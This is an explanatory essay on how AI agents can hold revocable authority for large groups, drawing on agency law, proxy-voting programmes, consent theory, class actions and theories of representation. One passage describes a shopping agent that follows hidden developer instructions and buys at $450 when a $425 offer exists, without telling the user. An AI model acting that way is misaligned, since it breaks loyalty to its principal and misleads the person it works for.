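# Revocable delegated authority for AI agents acting on behalf of many principals

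## What it means for an AI agent to act for a group

A buying group is a set of customers who purchase something together to get better terms than each would get alone. Suppose 1,000 households that need an electricity supplier leave the negotiation to an AI agent, a software system that can pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision. The agent collects offers, bargains with suppliers and accepts a contract that binds all 1,000 households, including those that never look at it. The households have delegated authority to the agent, and that authority is revocable because they can take it back.

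The terms for such an arrangement come from law and economics. Each household is a principal, a person or body that an agent acts for and that is bound by the agent's acts. The AI system is the agent. The electricity supplier is the counterparty, the outside party the agent deals with. The mandate is the authority the households have given, together with its purpose, limits and duration, and revocation means ending the mandate. For example, the mandate might let the agent sign one fixed-price contract, for at most two years and at no more than 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, and it might lapse if the agent has not made a deal by the end of March.

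AI agents that work for a single user are already on the market. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes how Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, could order groceries and book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser much as a person would. A single user who dislikes what such an agent is doing can stop it, but a member of the buying group who wants to stop the group's agent may find that the other 999 want it to continue.

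### Agency in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American legal definition of agency. It summarizes judge-made law and is not a statute, but courts rely on it. Agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that he agrees to have another, the agent, act on his behalf and under his control, and the agent agrees to do so. The principal keeps control after granting the authority. The relationship is also fiduciary, so the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job.

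Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that when an agent discloses its principal and has authority to make a deal, the contract is between the principal and the counterparty, and the agent is not a party to it. A supplier that signs with the buying group's agent can therefore hold all 1,000 customers to the deal. Riedl and Desai argue that if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, outsiders would stop trusting agents and trade through them would almost vanish.

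Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can revoke an agent's authority by telling the agent so, even after agreeing not to, except in special cases such as a power that secures a debt. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it, but a counterparty that has not heard of it may still be able to rely on apparent authority, the authority that it reasonably infers from the principal's conduct.

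The same rules barely cover groups. Two or more persons may appoint one agent as "coprincipals" in the same matter, but the single sentence that provides for this leaves open whether one coprincipal can revoke without the others. A group can also be a legal body in its own right, such as a cooperative, and the body is then the principal if the law governing it allows that. Households acting as coprincipals each hand over their own authority. If they are instead members of a cooperative, the cooperative hands over authority in its own name, and its rules on voting and leaving apply to them.

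### Why an AI system does not fit the definition

The legal definition requires two persons, and a computer program is not a person. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026), quotes the Restatement's position that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program has no legal capacity to hold rights or take on obligations. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020), read the Restatement the same way but expected truly autonomous systems to strain the rule.

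Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter (in effect the drafter) of the Restatement, regards agentic AI as a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys, and "not the common law agent of either". She argues in a forthcoming article, which Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, that an agent consents to the principal's control, whereas software does not consent to anything. An agent is also liable for losses it causes to its principal or to outsiders, so it needs assets of its own. Riedl and Desai add that the threat of financial and even criminal penalties disciplines human agents, and that software faces no such threat.

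So a person or firm is responsible for every act. When an Air Canada chatbot promised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 treated the bot as part of the airline's website, not as a separate entity, as Mik recounts. American statutes on electronic contracts follow the same principle. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026), a contract does not fail merely because an "electronic agent" formed it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Courts still have to decide when an action is attributable.

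Whether the buying group has a legal agent depends on how the households set up the AI system. If they hire a firm to run it, the firm can be their full legal agent, since it can consent, owe loyalty and pay damages, and the AI system is the tool it uses. If they run the software themselves, there may be no legal agent, only 1,000 people making contracts through a tool. Calling the AI system "the agent" describes its job and does not determine its legal status.

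Some legal scholars would go further and treat software agents as the law treats human ones. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject this because AI agents are "fundamentally software" and engineers can constrain them in ways nobody can constrain an employee. DeMott points out that agency law charges a principal with notice of material facts that the agent knows, so a user might count as knowing whatever the AI system had processed. All 1,000 households in the buying group would then legally count as knowing the contents of every document in the negotiation. Mik doubts that the rule can apply to AI systems, because it deals with human knowledge and nobody can easily extract what a neural network "knows". *The Phantom Agent* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which the law attributes an AI system's conduct to people for particular purposes without making the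 system a person. That seems to give advocates of legal personhood most of what they want, with far fewer drawbacks.

No American court or legislature appears to have overturned the instrument view in 2025 or 2026. The ruling that came closest to the question confirmed the view for one statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the federal anti-hacking law. Amazon had used the act to sue Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an assistant that shops on Amazon for its user. A district court barred the assistant from the site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. In doing so, it decided what Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls a question of first impression, meaning that no earlier decision had settled it. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, was "accessing" Amazon's computers, and wrote that the assistant,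 however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) stresses that the opinion is narrow, since the judges disclaimed any new legal regime for agentic AI and left tort claims open.

The judges' reasoning may not apply to a buying group. As Wu points out, it rested partly on the assistant running on the user's own computer. An agent for 1,000 households would more likely run on a firm's servers than in each household's browser, and the judges left open whether a provider's control over an agent could count as access on different facts. Wu proposes asking whom the agent was acting for, regardless of where it ran. This test is not the law, but it is the right one for a shared arrangement.

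Two US senators announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that the bill would make those who build and run agents liable when the agents hack something. The bill is not law, and it too places responsibility on people and firms rather than on the software. These developments are American, and courts in other countries can decide differently.

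The instrument view leaves a gap concerning control. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that a developer can give a shopping agent instructions, which the user never sees, to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. In Riedl and Desai's example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The buying group faces the same risk if the firm that runs its agent takes a commission from one of the suppliers.

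Agency law is useful here even where it does not strictly apply. Desai and Riedl use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and leave engineers to work out how software can do so. Kolt uses it alongside the economic theory of principals and agents, which studies what people gain and lose by delegating work to someone who knows more about it than they do. Both approaches draw on centuries of experience with representatives who exceeded their authority, and neither requires assuming that the software is a person.

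### One shared agent or 1,000 personal representatives

The households could share one AI agent that acts for the whole group, or each could have a personal representative, an agent that acts for that household alone. The representatives would argue over the offers and vote, and the group would take the winning contract.

Leaving works differently in each case. Suppose 520 personal representatives favour a tariff from renewable sources and 480 favour the cheapest one. A household that distrusts its representative can withdraw its mandate and vote for itself. Withdrawal ends only that member's mandate. If the household switches from the renewable tariff to the cheapest one, the count becomes 519 to 481. A single switch changes the outcome only if the vote was very close.

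A household cannot withdraw its own part of a shared agent's mandate, because the mandate has no separate parts. It can leave the group, in which case the agent goes on acting for the other 999, perhaps with a supplier that quoted its price for 1,000. Or it can stay and ask for dismissal, a collective decision by the group to end the agent's mandate. If 300 households want the agent dismissed and 700 do not, somebody has to decide whether 300 are enough, whether those 300 are still bound by a contract the agent signs next week, and who tells the supplier. Each of these decisions affects all the households, including those that were content with the agent.

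Each personal representative has a single principal, so it is clear to whom it owes loyalty, but somebody must design and run the process that turns 1,000 positions into one contract, and whoever does so has power over the result. A shared agent gives the supplier one party to deal with and gives each demand the bargaining power of 1,000 accounts. A group could also combine the two, with personal representatives voting on the instructions and a shared agent taking them to the supplier.

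### Where the difficulty lies

Delegating a task to an AI agent is difficult even for one principal. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, and whether it may pass part of the work to other agents. But the user can answer those questions as they come up.

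An agent usually cannot consult every member of a large group about each decision. For example, if an agent for a buying group of 1,000 households handled 40 offers in an afternoon, asking every household about each one would require 40,000 replies, and some offers would expire before the replies arrived. The agent has to rely on what members told it earlier or guess what they would have said.

The second problem is that the members disagree, which faster consultation would not fix. A household that charges a car overnight wants cheap power after midnight. A pensioner at home all day may care more about a fixed price, and a third household would pay extra for wind power. "Get us the best deal" has a reasonably clear but different meaning for each of them, so even a perfectly obedient agent would have to choose which meaning to follow.

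A right to revoke an agent's authority is of little use to members who never learn that they have a reason to use it, so someone has to monitor the agent. Each member has little incentive to do so. Suppose one household could spend an evening checking the draft contract and find a fee that costs every household $10 a year. The check would save the group $10,000 a year, but that household would keep only $10 of it. Most people will sensibly leave the job to someone else, and if they all do, nobody checks. AI may make this worse. Kolt argues that monitoring might fail with agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and work at great speed and scale.

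The parts of the arrangement address these problems, roughly in the order the households would meet them. First, the group has to grant authority, although most of its members may never reply to the invitation. The agent then follows somebody's judgement, and its fidelity is how closely its choices match those its principals would have made. It needs a way to choose when they disagree, and limits on what it may do under the grant. Members need a way to withdraw, and the group needs a way to dismiss a shared agent, possibly partway through a deal. The supplier knows all this while it bargains, and may offer less, or more, to an agent whose mandate could end at any time. Finally, accountability requires those on the agent's side to explain its conduct to the households, who can judge it and impose consequences.

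## How a group grants authority when most members never answer

Suppose the organisers of the buying group write to all 1,000 households to ask whether the AI agent may negotiate and sign for them, and 20 reply. The agent can get its mandate in several ways, some of which require much less of a household than others. A household can say yes itself, or give one instruction that covers later decisions. It can belong to a group whose majority decides for everyone. It can stay silent after a notice that explains how to refuse. Or it can do nothing while somebody else works out what it would have agreed to.

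### Express consent

A household gives express consent by signing a form or clicking a button. This allows the agent to act for that household but doesn't change its authority to act for the other 999. The consent is valid if the household understood what it was granting and was free to refuse, so fraud or threats invalidate it. It covers only what its terms state, so a household that agreed to a fixed price has not agreed to a variable one.

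Few people answer when asked for instructions. Vanguard, an American asset manager, runs index funds that own shares in many companies, and its managers normally vote those shares. In a 2024 pilot, it let investors in five funds choose a voting policy for their own portion instead. Kerber's *Vanguard bullish on proxy votes for the masses* reports that about 40,000 of the 2 million eligible investors, or 2%, signed up, while the managers kept voting for everyone else.

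Participation has since grown, from 82,000 investors in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026 (Vanguard, 2026). But the programme had also expanded to about 22 million eligible investors, by Vanguard's estimate, so the participation rate was still only about 2.3%.

Kerber first thought that clients might not care about corporate elections, but John Galloway, Vanguard's head of investment stewardship, told him that the company had trouble reaching people who hold its funds through brokers. Later figures partly support Galloway. In *Investor Choice* (2025), Vanguard said participation was on track to pass 10% among clients with accounts at Vanguard itself, and in 2026 it cited research in which 57% of investors wanted to take part. Clients with direct accounts may be keener, though, and even among them about nine in ten did not take part. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) give a further reason in *Shareholder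 Democracy with AI Representatives*. A single investor, like a household deciding whether to check the draft contract, usually gains too little from the effort, and better mailing lists would not change that.

The result also depends on who answers. Kerber reports that 24% of all participants in the pilot chose a voting policy friendly to environmental and social causes, compared with 78% of those who held a Vanguard fund devoted to such causes. If the 20 households that reply to the buying group mostly own electric cars, the agent will take its instructions mostly from electric-car owners.

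### One instruction for many decisions

A single reply can also cover later decisions. A household might tell the agent once to accept any fixed-price offer at least 10% below its current rate, and the agent would apply that standing instruction until the household changed it. The instruction is valid on the same terms as any other express consent, but the household has to foresee more when giving it.

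ExxonMobil has tried this with its retail investors, individuals who buy shares for themselves. They held nearly 40% of the company's shares but voted only a quarter of those, according to a document from the law firm Davis Polk. In September 2025 the company invited them to give a standing instruction to vote as its board recommends. They can apply it to every matter or exclude contested director elections and transactions that need shareholder approval. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had already asked for views on the idea in 2010, according to Skadden, another law firm.

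The obstacle was SEC Rule 14a-4(d), which limits a proxy, the authority to vote another person's shares, to a single meeting. For annual meetings, that must be the next one. On 15 September 2025, SEC staff wrote that they would not recommend enforcement of that limit if ExxonMobil ran the programme as it had described. Such a letter does not change the rule, and a court can disagree with it.

Participants can generally leave at any time without cost, but Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025) notes that a company may stop them opting out for a coming meeting once it has filed its proxy statement, the document that sets out what shareholders will vote on. They can still override the instruction for that meeting by sending in a proxy card. So participants may lose the simpler option of opting out at about the time they learn what the vote is about.

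The City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System, a pension fund, sued over Exxon's retail voting programme a month after its launch. Its *Class Action Complaint* (2025) argues that the SEC rule requires management to obtain active and informed consent, and that the right to cancel does not make up for the lack of consent, since shareholders can cancel any proxy. The fund alleges that the programme replaces informed participation with inertia. A New Jersey judge sent the case to Texas because its connection to New Jersey was too weak, according to Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas*, and that decision does not settle the question of consent.

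By 1 March 2026, more than 100,000 shareholders, who together held over 3% of the company's shares, had enrolled in the programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). On 10 March the board approved a plan to move the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, whose new laws favour boards in disputes with shareholders. Wilson (2026), in *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment*, points out that everyone who had enrolled for all matters would automatically vote for the move unless they intervened. Many had agreed to follow the board before it approved the plan.

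The move won 71.2% of the vote, according to ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Voting Results* (2026). The enrolled shares probably did not decide the outcome. Even if every share enrolled in March had voted yes, support among the remaining shares would still have been about 70%.

New York City's comptroller, acting for a city pension fund, asked shareholders at the same meeting to add other options to the programme, such as a general instruction to vote against management. The board called this illegal under state law, and the proposal got 23.5% of the vote. Vanguard's results suggest that the missing options matter. Its participants could choose among five policies in 2026, and the one that follows company boards drew 38% of selections, weighted by assets. Vanguard's investors and programme are different, but ExxonMobil cannot learn what its own shareholders would choose if it offers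 them only one option.

The law firm Seward & Kissel raises the more general concern in *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* that people who give a standing instruction may stop paying attention and never learn what is on later agendas. That is likely, but it does not make every standing instruction invalid, because a shareholder who would rather trust the board than read its papers has made a real choice. The objection is much stronger for a decision that nobody had in mind when the shareholder signed up. A buying group could address most of this objection by limiting the instruction to one type of contract and having it expire after a year.

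### Broad and dynamic consent in medical research

Medical researchers have long argued over how much research one consent should cover. A biobank stores blood samples and health records for studies that nobody has planned yet. Under broad consent, a donor agrees once to a wide range of future research, a committee reviews how researchers use the material, and the donor may withdraw later. UK Biobank recruited half a million people this way between 2006 and 2010. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) compared its participants with the general population and found that only 5.5% of the 9.2 million people invited had joined. Those who joined lived in less deprived areas and were less likely to smoke, so they were not representative of everyone invited.

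Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2015) describe the main alternative in *Dynamic Consent*. Each donor has an online account where researchers can ask about particular studies, and where the donor can change earlier answers and choose how often to be contacted. One household in the buying group could use such an account to approve each contract, while another could leave everything to the agent.

Some evidence suggests that people agree when researchers come back to them for permission, and that they value being asked. *Glad You Asked* (Ludman, Fullerton and colleagues, 2010) describes a study in which researchers asked 1,340 participants for fresh permission to put their genetic data in a federal database, and 86% agreed. In a follow-up survey of 365 of those who had agreed, 90% said being asked was important to them, and 40% called an opt-out system unacceptable. These people already knew the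 researchers, so the 86% is a poor guide to how strangers would respond to a buying group. The survey also left out everyone who had refused or never replied.

Dynamic consent still needs a rule for silence. If a donor ignores a message about a new study, the biobank has to treat that as a yes or a no. A sensible rule for the buying group would keep the agent to its existing limits unless a household agrees to widen them. The agent could then accept a slightly cheaper fixed-price offer without asking, but it could not move a silent household to a price that changes every hour.

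### Majority decisions

The member households vote on whether to appoint the agent, and the result binds all of them, including those that lost or did not vote. The philosophical question is why the result should bind households that did not vote for it.

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of authorization in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 16 he distinguishes the actor, who speaks and acts, from the author, who owns what the actor does. An agreement that the actor was authorized to make binds the author as if he had made it himself. A crowd becomes one "person" when a single representative acts for it with the consent of every member individually. The crowd is one person only because its representative is one, so its members remain separate authors. If they have limited the representative's authority, each owns only what he authorized. In chapter 17 Hobbes uses this account to explain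 how a state is founded. Each person promises every other to authorize the same man or assembly, on condition that the others do so too.

On this account a majority cannot create authority by itself, because authority comes from individuals. Hobbes argues in chapter 18 that by joining the assembly voluntarily, a dissenter tacitly agreed to accept whatever most of its members decided. John Locke took a similar view in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argues that people need unanimous consent to form a community, but afterwards the majority can act for all of it. Illness, business and differences of opinion, he says, make it nearly impossible to get everyone's consent to each later decision.

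Both arguments depend on the first agreement. Households make that agreement when they join a cooperative whose rules let a general meeting appoint an agent. If 1,000 households share only a postcode, they have made no such agreement, so 700 of them cannot appoint an agent for the other 300 by majority vote. A statute can take the place of the agreement, as American labour law does when it lets a union with majority support bargain for a whole workforce.

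A valid vote also needs proper notice and a subject within the group's purpose. Even then, if only 20 of the 1,000 households vote, 11 can commit everyone. A quorum, or minimum turnout, of 200 would prevent that, but a group with such low turnout would then be unable to decide anything.

Hobbes held that subjects cannot take back their authorization, which makes him an awkward guide to revocable authority. He used that claim to argue for an absolute sovereign. The buying group does not need it, and his account of who owns an agent's acts does not depend on it.

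### When silence counts as consent

Locke thought that people could also consent without saying or signing anything. He wrote that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even by lodging there for a week or travelling on the highway. David Hume objected in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared treating the peasant's staying as consent to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's rule because he could jump into the sea.

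A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), argued that silence can be consent under certain conditions. In his example, a chairman announces a new time for the next board meeting and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed. Their silence counts because they know the chairman is asking for their consent, they have a reasonable period to object and know when it ends, and they can object easily and without serious consequences. Without these conditions, people may be silent because they did not understand, did not hear or did not dare to speak. Simmons concluded that most citizens have never tacitly consented to their governments, since nobody has put such a choice to them.

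The organisers of the buying group could check their notice against the same conditions. A notice that lands in a spam folder fails because the household does not know it is being asked. A notice also fails if it requires a household to refuse by registered letter. Threatening refusers with a penalty tariff makes refusal too costly.

A household that stays silent may not have made a contract, even if it meant to agree. In the English case *Felthouse v. Bindley* (1862), an uncle offered his nephew £30 15s for a horse and wrote that he would consider it his unless he heard otherwise. The nephew wanted to sell but did not reply. The court found no contract, because the uncle had no right to make his nephew reply to avoid a sale. Courts make exceptions, for example where the parties' earlier dealings give silence a meaning, but a private organiser cannot normally make 980 strangers its principals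 by writing to them and treating silence as consent.

Legislators can allow a group to grant authority on behalf of members who never answer. Ohio lets a local government buy electricity for its residents on an opt-out basis if a majority of voters approve first. The government must tell residents that it will enrol them automatically unless they refuse, and must let them leave without a switching fee at least every three years. The scheme combines a majority vote with an individual right to refuse, so outvoted residents can still stay out.

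### What class actions put in the place of consent

The American class action is the most developed opt-out system. One or a few people sue on behalf of many others with similar claims. In most suits for money, the outcome binds every class member who did not opt out, including those who never opened the notice. Three Supreme Court decisions set out what absent members must get in return.

*Hansberry v. Lee* (1940) arose from an agreement among white property owners in Chicago to keep Black people out of their neighbourhood. It was to take effect only if the owners of 95% of the street frontage signed. Owners of only about 54% had signed, but in an earlier case the parties had told the court that the condition was met, and the court had enforced the agreement. When Carl Hansberry, who was Black, bought a house there, the Illinois courts held that the earlier case had been a class action and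 bound owners who had taken no part in it. The Supreme Court reversed, because a judgment can bind absent people only if somebody adequately represented their interests, and owners seeking to enforce the agreement could not represent those who wanted to resist it.

In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), a few gas royalty owners sued Phillips in Kansas for interest on late payments. They sued on behalf of about 33,000 owners, most of them in other states, whose claims averaged about $100. The plaintiffs mailed each owner a notice with an opt-out form, which 3,400 returned. The Kansas court excluded another 1,500 whom the mail did not reach, leaving 28,100. Phillips argued that owners outside Kansas should have had to opt in. The Supreme Court held that notice, a chance to take part, a chance to opt out and adequate representation were enough to bind those owners when the claims were mainly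 about money. It reasoned that an opt-in requirement would probably obstruct suits that are worth bringing only when many small claims are combined.

In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a class that would have settled the claims of a vast number of people exposed to asbestos. Those who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, while those who were still healthy wanted a fund that would last for decades and keep up with inflation. The same representatives acted for both groups, and nothing in the arrangement protected either from a deal that favoured the other. The Court also doubted that any notice could adequately inform people who might not know that they had been exposed or that they could become ill.

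The buying group could send every member a proper notice and still fail the test for adequate representation in *Amchem*. Its car owners and pensioners want different tariffs. If only the car owners write the agent's instructions, the pensioners have no representative, even though they can opt out.

A judge must also find a class settlement fair before it binds anyone. Courts accept silence because the judge does the checking that silent members do not, so class actions do not prove that silence is consent. A buying group that relies on silence but has no independent reviewer lacks this safeguard.

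### Hypothetical consent

Under hypothetical consent, someone asks what the members would have agreed to and acts on the answer, without needing to notify them. Doctors do this when they operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency, which is justified because the patient cannot reply and delay could be fatal. That justification ends when the patient wakes up and can answer. The organisers of the buying group never had it, because they can reach all 1,000 households.

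Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, an owner would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. Nobody has a right to buy it for $100 on Wednesday just because the owner would have agreed to that price on Monday. The fact that people would have agreed to a deal can be a reason to think it is fair or good for them, but it does not show that they agreed to it.

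People are also unreliable at predicting their own choices. Johnsson, Helgesson and colleagues (2010), in *Hypothetical and Factual Willingness to Participate in Biobank Research*, compared how many people said in surveys that they would donate with how many did. Actual willingness was higher than hypothetical willingness in 12 of 22 comparisons, lower in six and unclear in four. An organiser who claims to know what 980 silent households would say is guessing other people's choices, which should be harder than predicting one's own.

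Prediction is more useful once a mandate exists. Fulay and colleagues propose AI proxies that could estimate how an investor would vote if they had more time and knowledge. An investor can authorize a proxy to vote on these estimates, but predicting that the investor would authorize the proxy is not authorization.

### What 980 silent households prove

Suppose 2% of the 1,000 households act on the letter. The agent has 20 principals if the letter asks them to opt in and 980 if it asks them to opt out, even though the households' opinions may be the same in both cases.

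A little algebra shows how. Let *f* be the share of households in favour of the agent, and let *r* be the share that would bother to act if the default did not suit them. Assume that supporters and opponents are equally likely to bother. The number of principals is then:

- under opt-in, 1,000 × *f* × *r*
- under opt-out, 1,000 − 1,000 × (1 − *f*) × *r*

If half the households are in favour and 4% would bother to act, opt-in gives 20 principals and opt-out gives 980. Only 2% of households act under either rule, because the default already suits half of those who would bother. If just 10% are in favour, opt-in gives four principals and opt-out gives 964. The opt-out group is only 16 members smaller than in the first example, even though nine in ten households now dislike the plan. The difference between the two rules is 960 in both examples, because *f* cancels out when one formula is subtracted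 from the other. This leaves 1,000 × (1 − *r*), the number of households that would not act whatever they thought.

Defaults have large effects on real electricity customers too. Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic Uptake of Green Energy Promoted by Opt-Out Tariffs*, ran a randomized trial with about 40,000 German households on a supplier's website. Among those who bought a contract, about 7% chose green power when they had to select it themselves, and about 69% kept it when the website had already selected it. Households saw one version of the page or the other at random, so differences in prior opinion cannot explain the gap.

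The figure of 980 therefore shows only that 20 households objected and managed to say so. The rest may all have read the notice and liked the plan, or every household may have disliked it and only 2% got round to refusing. Staying in a class action can also mean little. *The Role of Opt-Outs and Objectors in Class Action Litigation* (Eisenberg and Miller, 2004) found that on average fewer than 1% of class members opt out. Yet *Consumers and Class Actions* (Federal Trade Commission, 2019), which examined consumer settlements, found that in the median case only 9% of the people who got a notice filed a claim for their money. People who do not collect money available to them have probably not weighed up the settlement and approved it.

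The organisers can find out more by telephoning 100 of the 980 households at random and asking whether each one knows that an agent will sign for it and knows how to refuse. If 90 know both, the group's silence begins to look like consent in Simmons's sense, but if only 15 do, the silence is not evidence of consent.

The opt-in figure measures opinion no better, since it counts every silent supporter as a refusal. The choice of default should therefore depend on which mistake does more harm. A royalty owner who wrongly stayed in the class in *Shutts* risked losing a claim of about $100, which was hardly worth suing over alone, but a household that wrongly stays in the buying group may have to pay a bad tariff for two years. Opt-out is easy to defend while the agent is only collecting offers, because silent households have nothing to lose yet. Silence should authorize the agent to sign a contract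 only where a statute or an earlier agreement allows it and leaving is cheap. Even then, one notice at the start is not enough. Federal class-action rules let a judge require a second chance to opt out once the terms of a settlement are known. The buying group should offer the same when the agent has a contract ready, in a letter that states the price.

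## Whose judgement the agent follows, and how well it matches its principals

Once the households have authorized an agent, it will face choices that their instructions do not settle, and some that their instructions settle badly. It could follow the instructions anyway, use its own judgement of what is good for the households, or try to choose as they would if they knew more. These are different standards for a representative, and an agent can meet one while failing the others.

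### One household, three offers

Suppose each household has a personal representative, and one household has told its representative to vote for the lowest fixed price. The household uses 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year. From its email, the representative has learned that the family will move out in a year. The household has also said that it would gladly pay a little more for wind power, but that it thinks green tariffs are a fraud. The group is voting on three two-year contracts, with prices invented for illustration:

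| Offer | Price per kilowatt-hour | Fee for leaving early | Cost to this household if it leaves after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 cents | $150 | $1,070 |
| B | 24 cents | none | $960 |
| C, which pays for a new wind farm | 24.5 cents | none | $980 |

A representative that follows instructions votes for A, which has the lowest price. One that uses its own judgement of the household's finances votes for B, which saves the family $110. One that predicts the household's informed choice might vote for C, since the family would probably pay another $20 for wind power if it knew this tariff was genuine.

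A representative with one principal can usually do the obvious thing and ask what the principal wants. The standard for whose judgement to follow matters when the household does not answer before the vote, or when it repeats an instruction that seems wrong based on the agent's calculations.

### Burke and the imperative mandate

Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774) is the classic defence of independent judgement. Bristol had just elected him to Parliament alongside Henry Cruger, who favoured binding instructions from voters. Burke replied that a representative owes voters "not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. He thought it made no sense for voters to decide before the discussion, hundreds of miles from those who would hear the arguments. He also held that Parliament serves the single interest of the whole nation,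 so the member Bristol elects is not Bristol's agent.

Burke's point about discussion fits the buying group well, because the agent hears what the suppliers offer and the households do not. His point about the nation fits badly, because the supplier is on the other side of a bargain and the agent has no duty to look after it. Something like Burke's argument could still apply inside the group, where each personal representative might vote for what is best for its own household or for all 1,000 households.

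Burke later acted against his constituents' wishes, and by 1780 they were so unhappy with him that he withdrew from the election. Bristol's voters could not remove him during the six years before that. A household that can revoke its agent's authority at any time risks less by giving it discretion, provided the household notices what the agent is doing.

The opposite of Burke's position is the imperative mandate, under which voters give a representative binding instructions and can recall one who disobeys. According to Karl Marx's *The Civil War in France* (1871), the Paris Commune planned a national assembly of such delegates. Modern constitutions tend to reject the idea. France's makes any imperative mandate void, and Germany's frees members of the Bundestag from orders and instructions.

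By contrast, agency law requires an agent to obey its principal's lawful instructions. The difference makes sense because a legislator makes rules for everyone, including people who voted for somebody else, while a household's representative mostly deals with the household's own money. Binding instructions do have a drawback in a negotiation, because nobody can foresee every offer. An agent told to refuse all exit fees would have to turn down a contract at 20 cents with a $5 exit fee.

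### What "delegate" and "trustee" bundle together

Political scientists call a representative who follows instructions a delegate and one who relies on his own judgement a trustee. Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representatives must act in people's interest and remain responsive to them, so neither model is adequate. In her view, someone who only carries out orders is a tool, and someone who keeps doing the opposite of what people want does not represent them, however good the results. Conflicts between a representative and the people should be rare, and when one occurs, the representative must be able to explain why what the people want is not in their interest. If the household's representative voted for B, it would have to tell the family about the exit fee and the move.

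Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) describes "gyroscopic" representatives, who don't fit neatly as either trustees or delegates. They follow their own convictions, and voters choose them because the voters already share those convictions. They use their own judgement, as a trustee does, yet do much of what a delegate would have done. Mansbridge later proposed replacing the idea of the trustee with a "selection model", in which voters rely more on picking the right person than on threatening to remove the wrong one. A household could likewise choose among agents with published priorities, much as Vanguard's investors choose among voting policies.

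Rehfeld (2009), in *Representation Rethought*, argues that "delegate" and "trustee" combine answers to three separate questions. In the buying group they would be:

- Does the representative aim at the good of its household or of the whole group?
- Does it rely on the household's judgement or its own?
- Does the prospect of dismissal or another sanction change what it does?

Each of the three questions has two answers, so there are eight types of representative instead of two. For example, a household could tell its representative to vote for the contract that is best for the whole group, and also tell it which contract that is. The representative would then have a trustee's aim but follow instructions as a delegate does. Penalties do not discipline software, so the question about sanctions applies to the firm that runs the system.

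In an earlier paper, *Democratic Lawmaking and Political Representation*, Rehfeld claims that once these questions are separated, no special ethics of representation is left, only the familiar conflict between democratic authority and substantive justice, or roughly, between people's right to decide and the right result. When a household chooses its own electricity contract, its right to decide should usually take priority, since it pays for its own mistakes. That argument is weaker for a shared agent, because one household's mistake can raise everyone's bill.

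Households can also choose different standards. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, imagines giving every citizen an AI agent that votes on legislation according to its owner's preferences. The owner decides how much freedom the agent has and when to step in. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who brings expertise the client lacks but still works for the client. A household could forbid exit fees and leave everything else to its representative. Most households will never touch such a setting, though, so in practice the organisers would decide for them by choosing the default.

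### Predicted votes and informed preferences

Fulay and colleagues propose AI proxies that would begin as delegates for mutual fund investors. A language model would learn each investor's views from questionnaires, open-ended questions and later corrections, then estimate how that investor would vote on each proposal. The fund would add up the estimates, giving more weight to larger investors.

Let *s*ᵢ be the amount that investor *i* has put into the fund. The investor's voting weight is that amount divided by the total:

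*v*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

If *q*ᵢ is the model's estimate of the probability that investor *i* would approve the proposal, then:

predicted support = *v*₁*q*₁ + *v*₂*q*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*q*ₙ

Suppose three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and the model puts their chances of approving at 55%, 10% and 90%. Predicted support is 0.275 + 0.03 + 0.18, or 48.5%. Fulay and colleagues would also allow the fund to round each investor's probability to a yes or a no before adding them up. The first and third investors would then count as full supporters, raising support to 70%. A fund that casts all its votes with the majority would therefore vote no without rounding and yes with it, using the same predictions. In the buying group, every household might count equally, with a weight of 1/1,000, but the organisers would still have to decide whether to round.

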